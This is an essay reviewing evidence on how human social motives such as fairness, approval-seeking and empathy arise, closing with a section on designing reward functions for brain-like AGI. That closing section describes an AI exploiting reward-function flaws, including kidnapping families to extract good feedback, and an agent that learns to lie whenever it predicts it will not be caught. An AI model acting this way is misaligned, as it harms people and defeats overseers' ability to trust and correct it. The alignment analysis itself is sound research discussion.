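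*The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies* (Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues, 2015) measured what children would give up for equality by testing 866 pairs aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. The children in each pair sat facing each other while an experimenter offered them food treats. One child could accept the division or refuse it, and if that child refused, neither got anything. Some offers gave each child one treat. Others gave the deciding child one treat and the other child four, or the deciding child four and the other child one.

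In all seven societies, children came to refuse the smaller share more often than they refused an equal one. They did so by age four to six in the United States and Canada, but not until about age ten in Mexico. Children refused the larger share in only three societies (the United States, Canada and Uganda), and they began several years after they began refusing the smaller one.

In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, getting one treat while another child gets four is worth 1 − 3α, so a child should refuse if α is above one-third. Getting four while the other child gets one is worth 4 − 3β, so she should refuse only if β is above 4/3. But Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is below 1, because anyone with a higher value would throw money away to be less far ahead. So unless extra treats mean very little to her, a child who refuses four of them is probably reacting to more than the unequal amounts. She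 may be thinking about how she looks to the child opposite, and Blake and colleagues also suggest a concern for reputation.

The two refusals probably have different causes. *The ontogeny of children's social emotions in response to (un)fairness* notes that people also refuse a smaller share when refusing doesn't affect anyone else, though less often than when a partner gets more. This fits Byrnes's idea that envy begins as ordinary frustration at missing something good. Rivalry may add to that frustration. At the Mexican site, a Maya village of about 500 people, most of the paired children already knew each other, and Blake's team suggests they might have felt less competitive.

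Refusing a larger share looks more like following a rule. In *No Signs of Inclusive Fitness or Reciprocal Altruism in Advantageous Inequity Aversion*, Antfolk, Marklund and colleagues (2023) found that Finnish children, some as young as five, would rather throw something away than have more than another child. The team also asked children to divide five erasers between themselves, a sibling, another child they knew and a stranger. An equal split required discarding one eraser. Neither kinship nor the hope of repayment seemed to explain the children's choices. Sympathy would be a poor explanation too, since throwing an eraser away makes nobody happier.

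An innate drive for fairness could mature between about six and eight, when children's adrenal glands start to release more hormones. Western children usually begin to refuse larger shares at around the same age. But children in India, Mexico, Peru and Senegal go through the same hormonal change, and Blake's team found no sign that they refused larger shares at the ages tested. The Ugandan children's schools had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers, who might have passed on their own norms. Children in the other four societies might also begin to refuse larger shares as adults, so the study is better evidence against a fixed schedule than against an innate drive of any kind.

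### How children come to share like their neighbours

Adults also differ between societies. Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the ultimatum game in fifteen small-scale societies in the 1990s and early 2000s. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money among the Machiguenga of Peru, who almost never refused a low offer, to more than half among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Some groups in Papua New Guinea refused offers of more than half, possibly because accepting a large gift there creates a burdensome obligation. Offers were generally higher in societies where people traded more in markets.

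The anger that makes people refuse low offers may be universal, but it evidently depends on what they count as an insult. Henrich's results show how much these ideas vary, but not how children acquire them. House, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2019), in *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development*, studied this in eight societies, with 255 adults and 833 children aged 4 to 17. Each participant could keep two rewards, or keep one and give one to an absent, anonymous person of about their own age. About 54% of the American adults gave one away, compared with 20% of Shuar adults in Ecuador and 20% of Hadza adults in Tanzania.

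After choosing, adults in seven of the societies said whether the generous or the selfish choice was more correct. People were more generous if they considered generosity correct, and also if others in their society did, even after accounting for their own opinion. We would expect the second effect if people care what their neighbours think, but it is only a correlation across seven societies, and some people may have adjusted their opinion to justify the choice they had just made.

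Children's choices began to resemble those of local adults at about age eight, and the resemblance became statistically reliable after about ten. In six of the societies, House and colleagues also showed some children a film in which a local adult called one choice right and the other wrong. Children were more likely to share if the adult had called the generous choice right, and less likely if the adult had called the selfish choice right. The generous message had a reliable effect from about age six or seven, which grew with age in much the same way in all six societies.

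House and colleagues interpret this as evidence of a universal human psychology for following norms, which makes children learn in more similar ways even as their behavior diverges. Punishing others for selfishness seems to develop similarly. In *Social norms and cultural diversity in the development of third-party punishment* (2020), a study of 603 children in six societies, children began to punish selfishness in middle childhood, at similar ages in all six.

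A special instinct for norms is only one possible explanation. Children everywhere get better at controlling their impulses and working out what adults expect, and adults everywhere reward good behavior. The child also watched the film just before choosing, so she may have wanted to please the experimenters. The recipient was as anonymous as the flood victims who received the woman's fifty dollars, yet people's willingness to give depended partly on what those around them considered right. This finding supports Byrnes's view that approval plays a large part in anonymous giving. It would be harder to explain if sympathy for strangers were a strong drive in its own right.

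### Babies with several carers

Hrdy and Burkart (2020), in *The emergence of emotionally modern humans*, think the first step in making approval matter more to humans than to other apes was a change in how our ancestors raised their young. A great ape mother holds her newborn almost constantly and rarely lets others hold it. But by about two million years ago, on their account, human ancestors had children who grew so slowly and were born so close together that mothers needed others to help feed them. Among the Aka, hunter-gatherers in Central Africa, babies become attached to six people on average.

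These helpers could choose whether to help, and even mothers' devotion became more conditional when they had little support. A baby who smiled or babbled at the right moment would get food and attention, and would learn to do it again. Since these babies were already clever apes with some grasp of what others wanted, they could also learn what pleased each carer. This first step requires only ordinary learning and rewards that had already evolved, in a new kind of childhood. Natural selection would then favour the babies who were best at pleasing people. This is an example of the Baldwin effect, in which animals first learn a behaviour and natural selection later makes it easier or more automatic.

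Some of the evidence comes from marmosets, small monkeys that also share the care and feeding of their young. Researchers separated marmoset twins from their parents for forty minutes a day during the twins' first two months. They answered the twins' calls with recorded parental calls, more consistently for one twin than for the other. The twin that received more consistent replies progressed faster to adult calls, which shows that a reply can shape an infant's behaviour even when no food comes with it.

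Marmosets readily share food and help one another, but they don't help more when others are watching. Hrdy and Burkart suggest that marmosets can't represent how they appear to others. On this account, concern for reputation requires both shared care and an ape's intelligence, which would explain why neither marmosets nor chimpanzees seem to have it. The explanation is hard to test because humans are the only living species with both traits.

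Rearing seems to affect how well children understand others. In one experiment, five-year-olds explained a game to an unseen partner, who they believed was either a toddler or a child of their own age. Those who had spent more days in day care before the age of four adjusted their explanations more to the partner's supposed age. But understanding a partner better is different from wanting the partner's approval. Apes raised by humans also come to understand humans better, yet they rarely point just to share an interest. A change in upbringing may therefore have been only the first step toward human social motives.

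Selection for pleasing carers needn't have changed rewards, either. Human newborns have about 10–14% body fat, compared with 3–4% in chimpanzees, and Hrdy and Burkart think this plumpness may have helped convince mothers a baby was worth raising. Selection could also have given babies better control of their voices. If selection did make others' approval more rewarding, the same-drives hypothesis would describe the start of the process and the changed-settings hypothesis would describe its result.

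### Approval as a way to teach norms

Cadenas (2023), in *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution*, argues that approval and disapproval spread norms by acting as reward and punishment. A scolding can teach a child not to eat a poisonous mushroom, and does far less harm than eating it would. Social feedback can also come sooner. If a farmer's crop fails, he may not know whether to blame the seed, the weather or his technique, but an experienced neighbour can frown while he is still planting.

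The update rule from the tofu-and-feta dispute shows how much this could matter. If the learning speed α is 0.1, removing nine-tenths of an error takes about 22 corrections. A farmer who learned only from one harvest a year would need about 22 years, while a child whose father reacted to every seed she planted could learn the same lesson in a morning.

The father must want her to learn the right lesson, and early human groups needed some reason to trust one another's reactions. Cadenas points to parents, who usually benefit if their children do well, and to the philosopher Kim Sterelny's account of collective hunting some 1.8 million years ago. In his account, the hunters were all present when they divided the meat, so they could see who took too much and had a reason to object. A simple norm of fair shares could then arise without an innate fairness rule. This would help explain the origin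 of that norm, which Byrnes's theory does not.

### Does approval have to be rewarding from the start?

Neither Hrdy and Burkart's account nor Cadenas's needs an innate reward for approval to get started. In Hrdy and Burkart's, food and care are enough. Cadenas proposes that babies learn to value approval because a happy carer tends to bring warmth and food, while an angry one may bring loud, unpleasant noise. Since other people's feelings predict so much of what happens to the child, she begins to use them as her own standard of good and bad. Cadenas thinks she can come to value approval for its own sake this way, although the argument is also compatible with an innate reward.

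Such a learned value could last as long as approval continued to bring benefits, and approval brings friends, partners and help throughout life. Similarly, people want money all their lives although it has no innate value, but they would soon lose interest in banknotes that no shop accepted. Learning explains less well why someone minds looking foolish in front of a stranger on a train, even though she will never see the stranger again and has a lifetime of evidence that such opinions have no consequences.

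One of Cadenas's own arguments could also explain why evolution would make approval innately rewarding. Foragers own little, so a good reputation may be a person's most valuable possession. If approval brought such benefits in every generation, babies who enjoyed it from the start would have had an advantage, because they could learn from every smile, while a baby who has to learn that smiles lead to food learns only when the food comes soon enough for her to connect the two.

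Cross-cultural studies can't easily show whether the value of approval is learned or innate, because children would adopt local norms in either case. A more informative study would compare children whose carers' approval reliably led to good treatment with children for whom it did not. If the value of approval is entirely learned, the second group should care much less about praise. If it is innate, they might still want praise but distrust the people who offer it. The results would still need careful interpretation, because neglect can also disrupt an innate drive, as Harlow's isolated monkeys suggest.

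## Evidence from adult humans: conditioning, brain imaging, brain damage and twins

It would be unethical to raise children whose carers' smiles led to nothing, but an experimenter can briefly reward an adult when another person is happy, and see whether the adult starts to care about that person's happiness. *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior* (2025), by Yi Zhang and Leor Hackel, psychologists at the University of Southern California, reports four online experiments of this kind with 1,500 American adults. Of all the evidence from adults, these experiments come closest to a direct test of the same-drives hypothesis.

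### Learning to care about a cartoon character

In the experiment Wachtel describes in *How the Brain Learns to Care*, participants watched a cartoon character in everyday scenes, such as playing with a dog or falling off a bike. After each scene, a number on the screen rose or fell to show what the participant had gained or lost. Some participants gained when the character was happy, and others gained when it was unhappy.

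Participants then saw the same character in new scenes that brought them no money. Those who had profited from its happiness reported more empathy with it and worked harder for rewards while looking at its positive emotions. In the last experiment, participants chose gift cards for the character, knowing which ones it would like. Sometimes choosing the card it preferred meant losing points. People who had learned to link its happiness with reward were more likely to choose that card anyway, or hesitated longer before choosing another.

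Because the scenes were new, participants couldn't rely on a familiar picture or a particular smile. They had to work out how the character felt, so the reward seems to have become attached to the idea of the character being happy. Under the same-drives hypothesis, new motives arise in this way.

Wachtel calls the effect "subtle but meaningful". Part of it may have come from the comparison group, who learned to enjoy the character's bad luck.

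The effect outlasted the payments, but this is a weak test of persistence because a purely learned value would last through a few unpaid scenes. Under the update rule that removes spillover, with a learning speed of 0.1, an expectation takes about seven unrewarded events to fall by half. In a harder test, researchers would tell participants that the payments had ended, show them the character being happy a hundred more times, and measure their generosity a month later.

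Adults also come to such an experiment with whatever social drives humans have. Byrnes's circuit could produce the same result if the payments shifted the friend-or-enemy setting towards "friend", because the character's happiness would then be rewarding in itself. But if both groups earned about the same amount overall, a setting that only counted good events around the character would not differ between them. The setting would have to depend on whether the character's fortunes rose and fell with the participant's own.

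Other experiments suggest that learned liking influences behaviour, though more in some people than in others. In *Autistic Traits Moderate the Impact of Reward Learning on Social Behaviour*, people who had learned more strongly to associate a face with reward threw the ball to that face more often in a game. Autistic traits did not seem to affect the learning, but they affected how much it changed people's behaviour. *Empathy and Prosocial Learning* describes three experiments in which 1,188 people had to learn which choices would benefit real people in need. Manipulating their empathy made no difference to how well they learned, although people who felt more concern learned slightly better. Reports of greater empathy are therefore weaker evidence of a new motive than the gift-card choices.

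### Praise and money in the striatum

Brain imaging might offer a more direct way to test whether approval is a basic reward. For *Processing of social and monetary rewards in the human striatum*, Izuma, Saito and Sadato (2008) scanned 19 people as they won money and as they learned that others thought well of them. Both experiences activated overlapping areas of the striatum, which also responds to food and drink.

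*Processing of the Incentive for Social Approval in the Ventral Striatum* (Izuma, Saito and Sadato, 2009) describes a second experiment, in which 23 people decided whether to give 500 yen (about five dollars) to each of 78 real charities or keep it. For half of the session, participants saw a recording of two people who they believed were watching their choices live. They donated more often when they thought they were being watched. The ventral striatum was especially active just before they gave in public and just before they kept the money in private. Giving in public brings approval, and keeping the money in private brings money without disapproval, so the region seems to represent the value of both approval and money on a common scale.

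This shows that approval affects decisions while people are making them, but it doesn't show that approval is innately rewarding. Money activates the same region, and nobody is born wanting banknotes. A standard version of the learning rule, for events that unfold over time, shows why the two cases are hard to tell apart. Leaving out a factor that discounts the future, the error signal is

δ = r + V(next) − V(now)

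where r is the reward arriving at this moment, V(now) is what the learner expected a moment ago, and V(next) is what it expects from here on. Suppose a compliment comes as a complete surprise, so that V(now) is 0. If approval is innately rewarding, r might be 0.5 and V(next) 0. If a compliment only predicts future help and friendship, r is 0 and V(next) might be 0.5. In both cases δ is 0.5, and a scanner that detects δ in the striatum would record the same thing.

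The striatum is also the wrong place to look for an innate trigger, because it belongs to Byrnes's Learning Subsystem. The trigger would probably be in the hypothalamus or brainstem. *A common neural code for social and monetary rewards* (Wake and Izuma, 2017) proposes that the striatum represents praise and money with the same pattern of activity, but even if it does, that only tells us about the signal after it reaches the striatum. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) explores how conditioning and learning from others could shape what people find rewarding in the first place, which would make an innate trigger even harder to identify.

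Two other imaging results are relevant to strangers and fairness. Izuma and colleagues describe an experiment by Harbaugh and colleagues in which donations were anonymous. The striatum was more active when a charity was going to receive more money, even if the participant had no choice about the transfer, and more active still if the transfer was voluntary. Imagined admiration explains the compulsory case poorly, because someone who had no choice did little to admire. So people like the flood donor may get some reward just from knowing that somebody is better off. In *Social comparison affects reward-related brain activity in the human ventral striatum*, pairs of people lay in adjacent scanners and earned money for correct answers. Activity in each person's ventral striatum depended partly on what the other was paid. That fits a reward for doing better than others, or a dislike of doing worse,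 but the response could also be learned.

### A damaged or missing cortex

Brain damage can show which parts of the brain a motive depends on. In 1999 Steven Anderson, Antonio Damasio and colleagues described two young adults who had damage to the prefrontal cortex from before they were sixteen months old. Both had grown up in stable homes and had normal basic intelligence, but they lied, stole and showed little remorse. They also reasoned about moral problems in the self-centred way typical of children, whereas people who suffer similar damage as adults may also behave badly but can usually still explain what is right.

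The two patients' hypothalamus and brainstem were presumably intact. If so, innate drives were not enough to give them ordinary moral motives without the prefrontal cortex. Byrnes could say that they lacked a region that normally learns how social situations will feel, while an evolutionary psychologist could say that they had lost specialised moral machinery. The difference between early and late damage favours the learning explanation, since the region seems to matter most while children are acquiring moral knowledge. But an innate mechanism that needs experience to mature would produce the same difference, and two patients are too few to settle the matter.

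Children with hydranencephaly have almost the opposite condition. They lack nearly all of the cortex but have a brainstem, a cerebellum and a few other structures. Most die within a year, although some live for decades. Scientific American reports that at least a few of them smile, laugh and cry, distinguish familiar people from strangers, and prefer some kinds of music. In *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007), the neuroscientist Björn Merker used such cases and evidence from animals to argue that the upper brainstem brings together what an animal attends to, what it does and what it wants, and that it can support consciousness without a cortex.

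If he is right about motivation, these children support Byrnes's view that basic social reactions come from old parts of the brain. However, Aleman (2014), who surveyed these children's caregivers, notes that the children's experience can only be studied indirectly. Most have severe motor disabilities, and their expressions are easiest to assess over time in familiar surroundings. Their caregivers are therefore best placed to notice a smile, but are also the most likely to hope for one. Recognising a carer also requires some learning, so the children's remaining brain structures must be able to learn.

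The children smile at familiar voices, but nothing in these reports suggests that they care what others think of them or how others divide a cake. They probably couldn't without the concepts that the cortex provides. Familiar companions also soothe infant monkeys, so the children's reactions could come from drives that humans share with many other mammals.

### Understanding people without caring about them

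Byrnes points to sociopaths who understand people well but lack ordinary social motives. They are a problem for any theory that relies only on a rich world model and drives for food, warmth and safety. He uses "sociopath" for people most researchers would call psychopaths, who charm and deceive others without guilt. In *Social drives 2*, he adds that the diagnosis of antisocial personality disorder covers at least two groups, and that his argument concerns people with low arousal, not those mainly prone to anger.

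If the violinist's arousal at her teacher's smile were 0.1 instead of 0.9, her reward in Byrnes's circuit would fall from 0.43 to about 0.05. Arousal doesn't multiply the rewards of eating in the same way, so Byrnes expects sociopaths to enjoy food as much as anyone. He thinks weak Approval Reward explains why they appeal so readily to pity, which the psychologist Martha Stout considers a warning sign. Approval Reward makes most people dislike looking pathetic, but someone who barely feels it can ask for pity, which is effective, without minding how they look.

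The argument works only if sociopaths are otherwise normal. Their world model, their other drives or their upbringing might also be unusual, and any of these could explain the missing motives.

Psychopaths seem to understand people well in many respects. Scientific American's *Inside the Mind of a Psychopath*, written by researchers who have interviewed hundreds of prisoners, describes psychopaths as likeable when they want to be. PsyPost's *Researchers studied psychopathy and mind reading ability* covers a study by Gillespie and Abu-Akel in which people who scored higher on psychopathic meanness were less likely to read too much into what others were thinking. People with a generally poor model of other minds would be unlikely to make fewer mistakes of this kind.

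But people with psychopathic traits may not use their understanding of others in the usual way. Hot Air's *How psychopaths see the world* (2018) describes an experiment with 106 prison volunteers. They saw a picture of a figure in prison clothes facing left or right, with two red dots on the wall, one of which was sometimes behind the figure. They had to report either how many dots they could see or how many the figure could see. People are normally slower to report their own count when the figure sees a different number, because they take in its point of view without trying. Prisoners with stronger psychopathic traits showed less of this interference, although they could take the figure's point of view when the task required it.

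A defender of the same-drives hypothesis could use this to reply that a child who doesn't automatically notice what others see and feel gets fewer chances to link those feelings with her own rewards, so she may grow up indifferent to them without lacking any drive. But the lack of concern could also come first. If other people's feelings bring a child no reward, she has little reason to keep track of them and never forms the habit. A study that followed children from infancy could show whether the lack of attention or the lack of concern comes first.

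It is less clear that psychopaths' other drives are normal. The prison interviewers say that psychopaths "don't feel particularly deeply about anything at all". If all their rewards were weak, they would learn weaker desires of every kind, including social ones. However, a general weakness would not explain why many of them go to such trouble for money and excitement. Many also want status, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that they have little desire for approval. Byrnes can attribute this to a separate drive to be feared, or to the practical benefits of status, but he then needs evidence that psychopaths value being feared more than being admired.

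Upbringing does not seem to be the main cause of callous and unemotional traits, such as a lack of guilt. In 2005, Essi Viding and colleagues used teachers' ratings of seven-year-old twins to estimate that genes accounted for about two-thirds of the difference between the most callous children and the rest. Byrnes also prefers to explain personality by inherited differences in drives, but he points out that genes can act through experience. For example, a baby who rarely smiles back may receive less affection and learn less from it.

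Experiments on ordinary people also suggest that understanding others motivates people less than sharing their feelings does. In *Empathy and correct mental state inferences both promote prosociality*, participants watched videos of people talking and then had chances to help them. They helped somewhat more when they had correctly inferred what the person was thinking. Seeing an emotional video instead of a neutral one had a much larger effect.

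Byrnes's argument from sociopathy is fairly strong evidence that human social motives depend on some innate social drive. It provides little evidence about whether that drive changed after humans separated from other apes, because if rats had the same circuit, a rat with low arousal should also care less about its companions. The argument therefore counts against Atzil and colleagues' explanation of social motives by infants' bodily needs, but not against a same-drives hypothesis that includes an inherited social circuit.

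Zhang and Hackel's method could be used to extend the test to people with strong callous traits. If they learned to value the character's happiness as readily as others did, and kept valuing it as long, then the learning would not depend on a social drive. If they learned which scenes brought rewards but felt nothing new for the character, the conditioning in ordinary people probably relies on such a drive.

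### People who give a kidney to a stranger

At the opposite extreme, some people give a kidney to somebody they have never met. *Choosing Not to Eat Meat*, a paper on vegetarian children, cites estimates of more than 1,000 such donations in the United Kingdom and about 4,000 in the United States between 2001 and 2022. That is about 180 a year in the United States, or fewer than one for every million people. These donors accept surgery and the loss of an organ for a person who will probably never thank them, so they meet the test of concern for strangers far better than someone who sends fifty dollars.

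Amormino, Ploe and Marsh (2022), in *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists*, gave questionnaires to 61 kidney donors and 58 similar people who had not donated. The donors cared more about preventing harm, but no more about other moral concerns, such as loyalty or respect for authority. They were more inclined to think people should help strangers as much as those close to them, but no more willing to accept harming one person to help others. In most respects, this is the reverse of the pattern in psychopathy.

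The kidney donors' specific concern with harm suggests that sympathy for strangers can be powerful in itself, at least in a few people. That conflicts with the idea that approval must dominate whenever the victim is a stranger. If the donors had acted mainly from a strong desire for approval, we might expect them to care more about social rules in general. But they answered the questions after donating, and giving a kidney might change how someone thinks about harm.

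The review *Psychopathy to Altruism* reports that, on average, donors also have a larger right amygdala than other people, even after allowing for overall brain size, and react more strongly to fearful faces. Psychopaths tend to have a smaller amygdala and weaker reactions to facial expressions. In Byrnes's terms, a stronger reaction to fear could raise arousal, and so increase the reward for helping even someone the donor barely knows. This would be a difference in settings between members of the same species. But the amygdala also learns, so its size in adults could partly reflect how they have lived.

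*Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations* extends this work to 347 unusual altruists from six groups, including 27 people who received medals for risking their lives to save others. It argues that acts this rare are unlikely to come from learned behaviour or norms. This conclusion seems hasty, because a rare act can follow from a rare set of beliefs, and some extraordinary altruists give religious reasons or say they want to do as much good as possible.

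Ideas could do this by directing a motive that people already have. In *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*, Persson and Savulescu (2017) respond to the psychologist Paul Bloom and the philosopher Jesse Prinz, who argue that empathy is a bad moral guide because it favours people who are nearby, familiar and few. Persson and Savulescu agree that spontaneous empathy has these biases, but they define empathy as imagining what someone else feels, which people can do on purpose. A man who learns that he will be in severe pain next year may feel little at first. He can reason that the pain will be just as real when it comes, picture it in detail, and so become more concerned to prevent it. He can do the same for a stranger whose appearance puts him off, once he sees that the stranger's looks don't affect how much the suffering matters.

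When many people are suffering, they suggest picturing one person and then remembering that each of the others suffers as much. Byrnes's formula shows how this might work for the flood donor, whose spontaneous thought of the victims produced a reward of only −0.018. If she pictures one frightened child until her liking rises to 0.4 and her arousal to 0.5, with the child's feeling still at −0.9, the reward is −0.18, ten times as strong. The circuit still doesn't multiply by the number of victims, so she has to do that by reasoning.

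This is a good argument for the same-drives hypothesis, since apes presumably cannot reason in this way, and the drive that the reasoning directs could be an old one. Its limit, which Persson and Savulescu acknowledge, is that deliberate imagining takes effort, so a person needs some reason to begin. They think that weak spontaneous empathy, together with the judgement that the suffering matters, may be enough. Someone who felt no concern, such as Byrnes's sociopath, could follow every step of the reasoning and still not bother to picture the child.

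### What twins can show about fairness

The contrast between donors and psychopaths raises the question of how far such differences are inherited. Twin studies estimate this by comparing identical twins, who share essentially all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar environments, a simple estimate of heritability is

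h² = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

For example, correlations of 0.4 and 0.2 give a heritability of 0.4, which means that genetic differences account for 40% of the variation in that population.

Björn Wallace and colleagues (2007) had Swedish twins play the ultimatum game for real money. They estimated that genes explained more than 40% of the variation in which offers people refused. Growing up in the same home mattered much less, according to MIT News' *Genes influence people's choices in economics game* (2007). Reuter, Felten and colleagues (2013), in *The influence of dopaminergic gene variants on decision making*, note that the twin study available at the time found no genetic influence on the offers people made. This is possibly because offers are a poorer guide than refusals to how a player feels. A proposer has to guess what the other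 player will accept, so a selfish person and a fair one may make the same offer.

Later results are broadly similar but less precise. In *Substantial Heritability Underlies Fairness Norm Adaptation Capability and its Neural Basis*, Jin, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had 93 pairs of Chinese twins respond to offers of 4% to 50%. They separated how much people cared about fairness from how quickly they adjusted to a new normal level of offers, and found both moderately heritable. With so few pairs, the simple formula would have a standard error of nearly 0.4 if the correlations were 0.4 and 0.2. Jin's team used more elaborate statistics, but the estimates are still rough. In *Heritability of decisions and outcomes of public goods games*, Hiraishi, Shikishima and colleagues (2015) asked twins how much they would contribute to a group. Heritability was fairly low, though higher when the twins knew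 that others had contributed a lot.

These results suggest that people's sense of fairness doesn't come entirely from their upbringing. They don't show that it depends on a special drive, because genes also affect temper, patience and learning speed, all of which could influence how someone reacts to a low offer.

### Why differences between people may not explain the difference from apes

Heritability concerns why people differ from one another, not why humans as a group differ from chimpanzees. In a passage quoted in *The Ultimatum Game* (2007), a blog post on their study, Wallace and colleagues similarly explain that heritability measures genetic variation around an average and gives no direct evidence of how the average evolved.

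In the ultimatum game, for example, genes may account for 40% of the variation in how Swedes respond to offers, yet the Machiguenga of Peru almost never refuse low ones. Few researchers would attribute the difference between the two societies to genes, since their trade and local customs differ so much. Similarly, a trait could be highly heritable among humans even if the average human differed from the average chimpanzee mainly because of upbringing.

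The reverse is also possible. Suppose a mutation a million years ago made eye contact more rewarding, and everyone alive today has inherited it. The mutation could be the main reason humans care about their reputation, but it would contribute nothing to heritability, because nobody lacks it. Similarly, people have two legs because of their genes, but when someone has only one, the cause is usually an accident or a disease.

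Twin studies do show heritable variation that natural selection could have acted on. Breeders use the equation R = h² × S to predict how fast a trait will change, where h² is the trait's heritability, S is how far the parents of the next generation differ on average from the population, and R is the resulting change in their offspring. If the heritability of some social motive were 0.4 and parents exceeded the population average by only 0.01 standard deviations, the motive would strengthen by 0.004 standard deviations per generation. After 1,000 generations, or about 25,000 years, the average would have risen by four standard deviations, provided that new mutations maintained the variation. Humans have had more than 200 times as many generations since they separated from chimpanzees.

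To find out whether anything like this happened, geneticists would need to study DNA that nearly all humans share and other apes lack. The most informative cases might be rare people in whom a mutation has undone one of these changes. If such a person understood other people normally but cared unusually little about what others thought, the affected gene would be a good place to start looking for an altered drive.

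## Whether an animal-derived reward specification would be enough for a brain-like AGI

Finding a drive that changed in human evolution would help explain human motives, but a programmer who wanted to build similar motives into a machine would need much more detail. The finding that rats dislike their companions' distress may be true, but it isn't a reward specification because it leaves open what counts as a companion, which signs of distress the rat responds to, and how much food the rat would give up to end the distress.

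### What a specification has to contain

We can write an agent's total reward at any moment as

R = Σ gᵢ · sᵢ · kᵢ · fᵢ

where the sum covers every drive. The trigger f measures how well the situation matches what a drive responds to. The gate g is 1 if the drive is switched on and 0 if it isn't, as when an animal has just eaten and food stops being rewarding. The sign s is +1 for a reward and −1 for a punishment, and k is the drive's strength. The programmer also needs two things that are not in the formula. Learning rates set how fast the learned parts of a trigger change and when they stop changing, and a developmental schedule sets how the gates and strengths change with age.

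If mice have a sympathy circuit like the one Byrnes proposes, they could supply a good part of its specification:

| Part | What it settles | What mice could supply | What would have to come from primates or humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers | Who counts as another individual, and what shows how they feel | Detectors for touch, smell and squeaks | Detectors for faces and gaze (monkeys or apes), and for speech and laughter (humans) |
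| Gates | When a feeling in the agent's thoughts belongs to someone else | The basic circuit | Any connection that only apes or humans have |
| Signs | Whose distress is unpleasant and whose is pleasant | The neurons that store the friend-or-enemy setting | The starting value for a stranger (humans, with apes for comparison) |
| Strengths | How much sympathy counts against other drives | A range of values, from different strains and species | The human value |
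| Learning rates | When the detector of feelings learns and when it pauses | The chemistry of the pause | Confirmation that humans use the same mechanism |
| Schedule | When each part starts to work | The order of events | The timing, over a childhood of many years (humans) |

Even a perfect measurement of a drive's strength in mice would be hard to use. Only the ratios between drives matter, because multiplying every reward by ten leaves an agent's choices unchanged. If a mouse works three times as hard for food as for company, we learn the ratio between hunger and a social drive, but the machine won't have hunger. We still can't determine how strong sympathy should be relative to a reward for finishing assigned work, because mice have no such reward.

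Byrnes describes a trade-off in learning rates in *Reward Function Design*. If an agent's desires keep adjusting to its reward function, it will eventually find errors in that function and exploit them. In his example, an AI that gets its reward from human feedback kidnaps people's families to make them give good feedback. But if the desires stop adjusting early, the agent is stuck with the ones it formed as a beginner. Byrnes has no general solution, but he thinks the brain partly avoids the problem by pausing particular kinds of learning in particular situations, so a programmer would need to know which kinds and which situations.

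The number of drives is a further obstacle. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, point out that the cortex and cerebellum repeat a few cell types many times, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain a huge variety of specialised types. They compare the hypothalamus and brainstem to "business logic", the part of a company's software that handles tax rules and other special cases. Even swallowing needs a circuit that times dozens of muscles in the head and takes account of breathing. Researchers can't infer one such circuit from another, so they may have to study thousands of cell types one by one. Chen and Macosko developed this argument in discussion with Byrnes, so it doesn't independently support his model. However, several atlases of the mouse brain, including one from their own laboratories, show the same pattern of cell types.

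Chen and Macosko cite case studies in which electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus made patients feel despair, shame or extreme generosity. These cases provide direct human evidence about feelings such as shame, which would be hard to study in mice. But they cover only a few patients, and a current can also affect fibres that merely pass through a region, so they are a better guide to where to look than to what the circuits compute. Mouse data alone could also miss changes in what human cells respond to, which AZoLifeSciences' *Study Sheds Light on Development and Evolution of the Human Hypothalamus* (2025) mentions among the differences in human subcortical structures.

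An accurate copy of a drive can still produce the wrong behaviour in a new environment. Caribou time their migration by day length, while the plants they eat grow according to temperature. Chen and Macosko note that climate change has put the two out of step, but the caribou still migrate by day length. An AGI in a data centre with drives copied from a mouse would face a much bigger change of environment.

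### Why a simple rodent drive could backfire

Suppose rats help one another only because they find a happy squeak rewarding. A programmer could easily build a similar reward for human laughter from a microphone and a program that recognises laughter, but a clever agent would soon learn to get the reward by playing recordings.

Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviourist" if it depends only on outward things, such as the agent's actions and the state of the world. He expects almost any such function to produce an agent that schemes, because punishing it for lying and punishing it for getting caught lying are the same signal.

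Suppose a lie gives an agent a reward of 1 when nobody notices and −2 when somebody does, and that people notice half of its lies. An agent with a poor world model can't tell which lies people will notice, so it learns the average value of lying, which is −0.5, and stays honest. A second agent has the same reward function but a better world model, and can predict which lies people will notice. It learns that an unnoticed lie is worth 1, so it lies when it expects nobody to notice, and behaves worse than the first agent.

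Byrnes thinks human social drives differ because they also respond to thoughts. He imagines an all-powerful being who offers him a series of secret deals that harm aliens too far away ever to affect him. He accepts the first, which puts a speck of dust in one alien's eye and saves 100,000 people from HIV. By the tenth day, the being is offering to vaporise a planet of happy aliens in exchange for a small bubble tea for his spouse. An agent with a behaviourist reward function would have learned from the earlier deals that hurting aliens leads to reward. Byrnes would refuse because the thought of the aliens' suffering is itself immediately unpleasant.

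The example is persuasive about harms that people picture clearly. It is less informative about the many small harms that people do to strangers without thinking about them, which Byrnes's theory implies would bring no punishment. Still, it identifies what an animal-derived specification most needs, which is a circuit that reads feelings out of learned concepts. If mice have such a circuit, copying their drives could supply the part that is hardest to invent. If they have only squeak detectors and similar mechanisms, a faithful copy would give a brain-like AGI a behaviourist reward function.

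### Byrnes's programme and the maps it needs

Byrnes wants researchers to work out the exact inputs and outputs of the circuits behind human social instincts, and then how a lifetime of learning turns those outputs into friendship, guilt and moral opinions. He complains that neuroscientists have written thousands of papers on how brains learn from reward but very few on how brains calculate it. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he also proposes a similar research programme for computer scientists, who have mostly studied how to maximise a reward function and seldom what to put in one.

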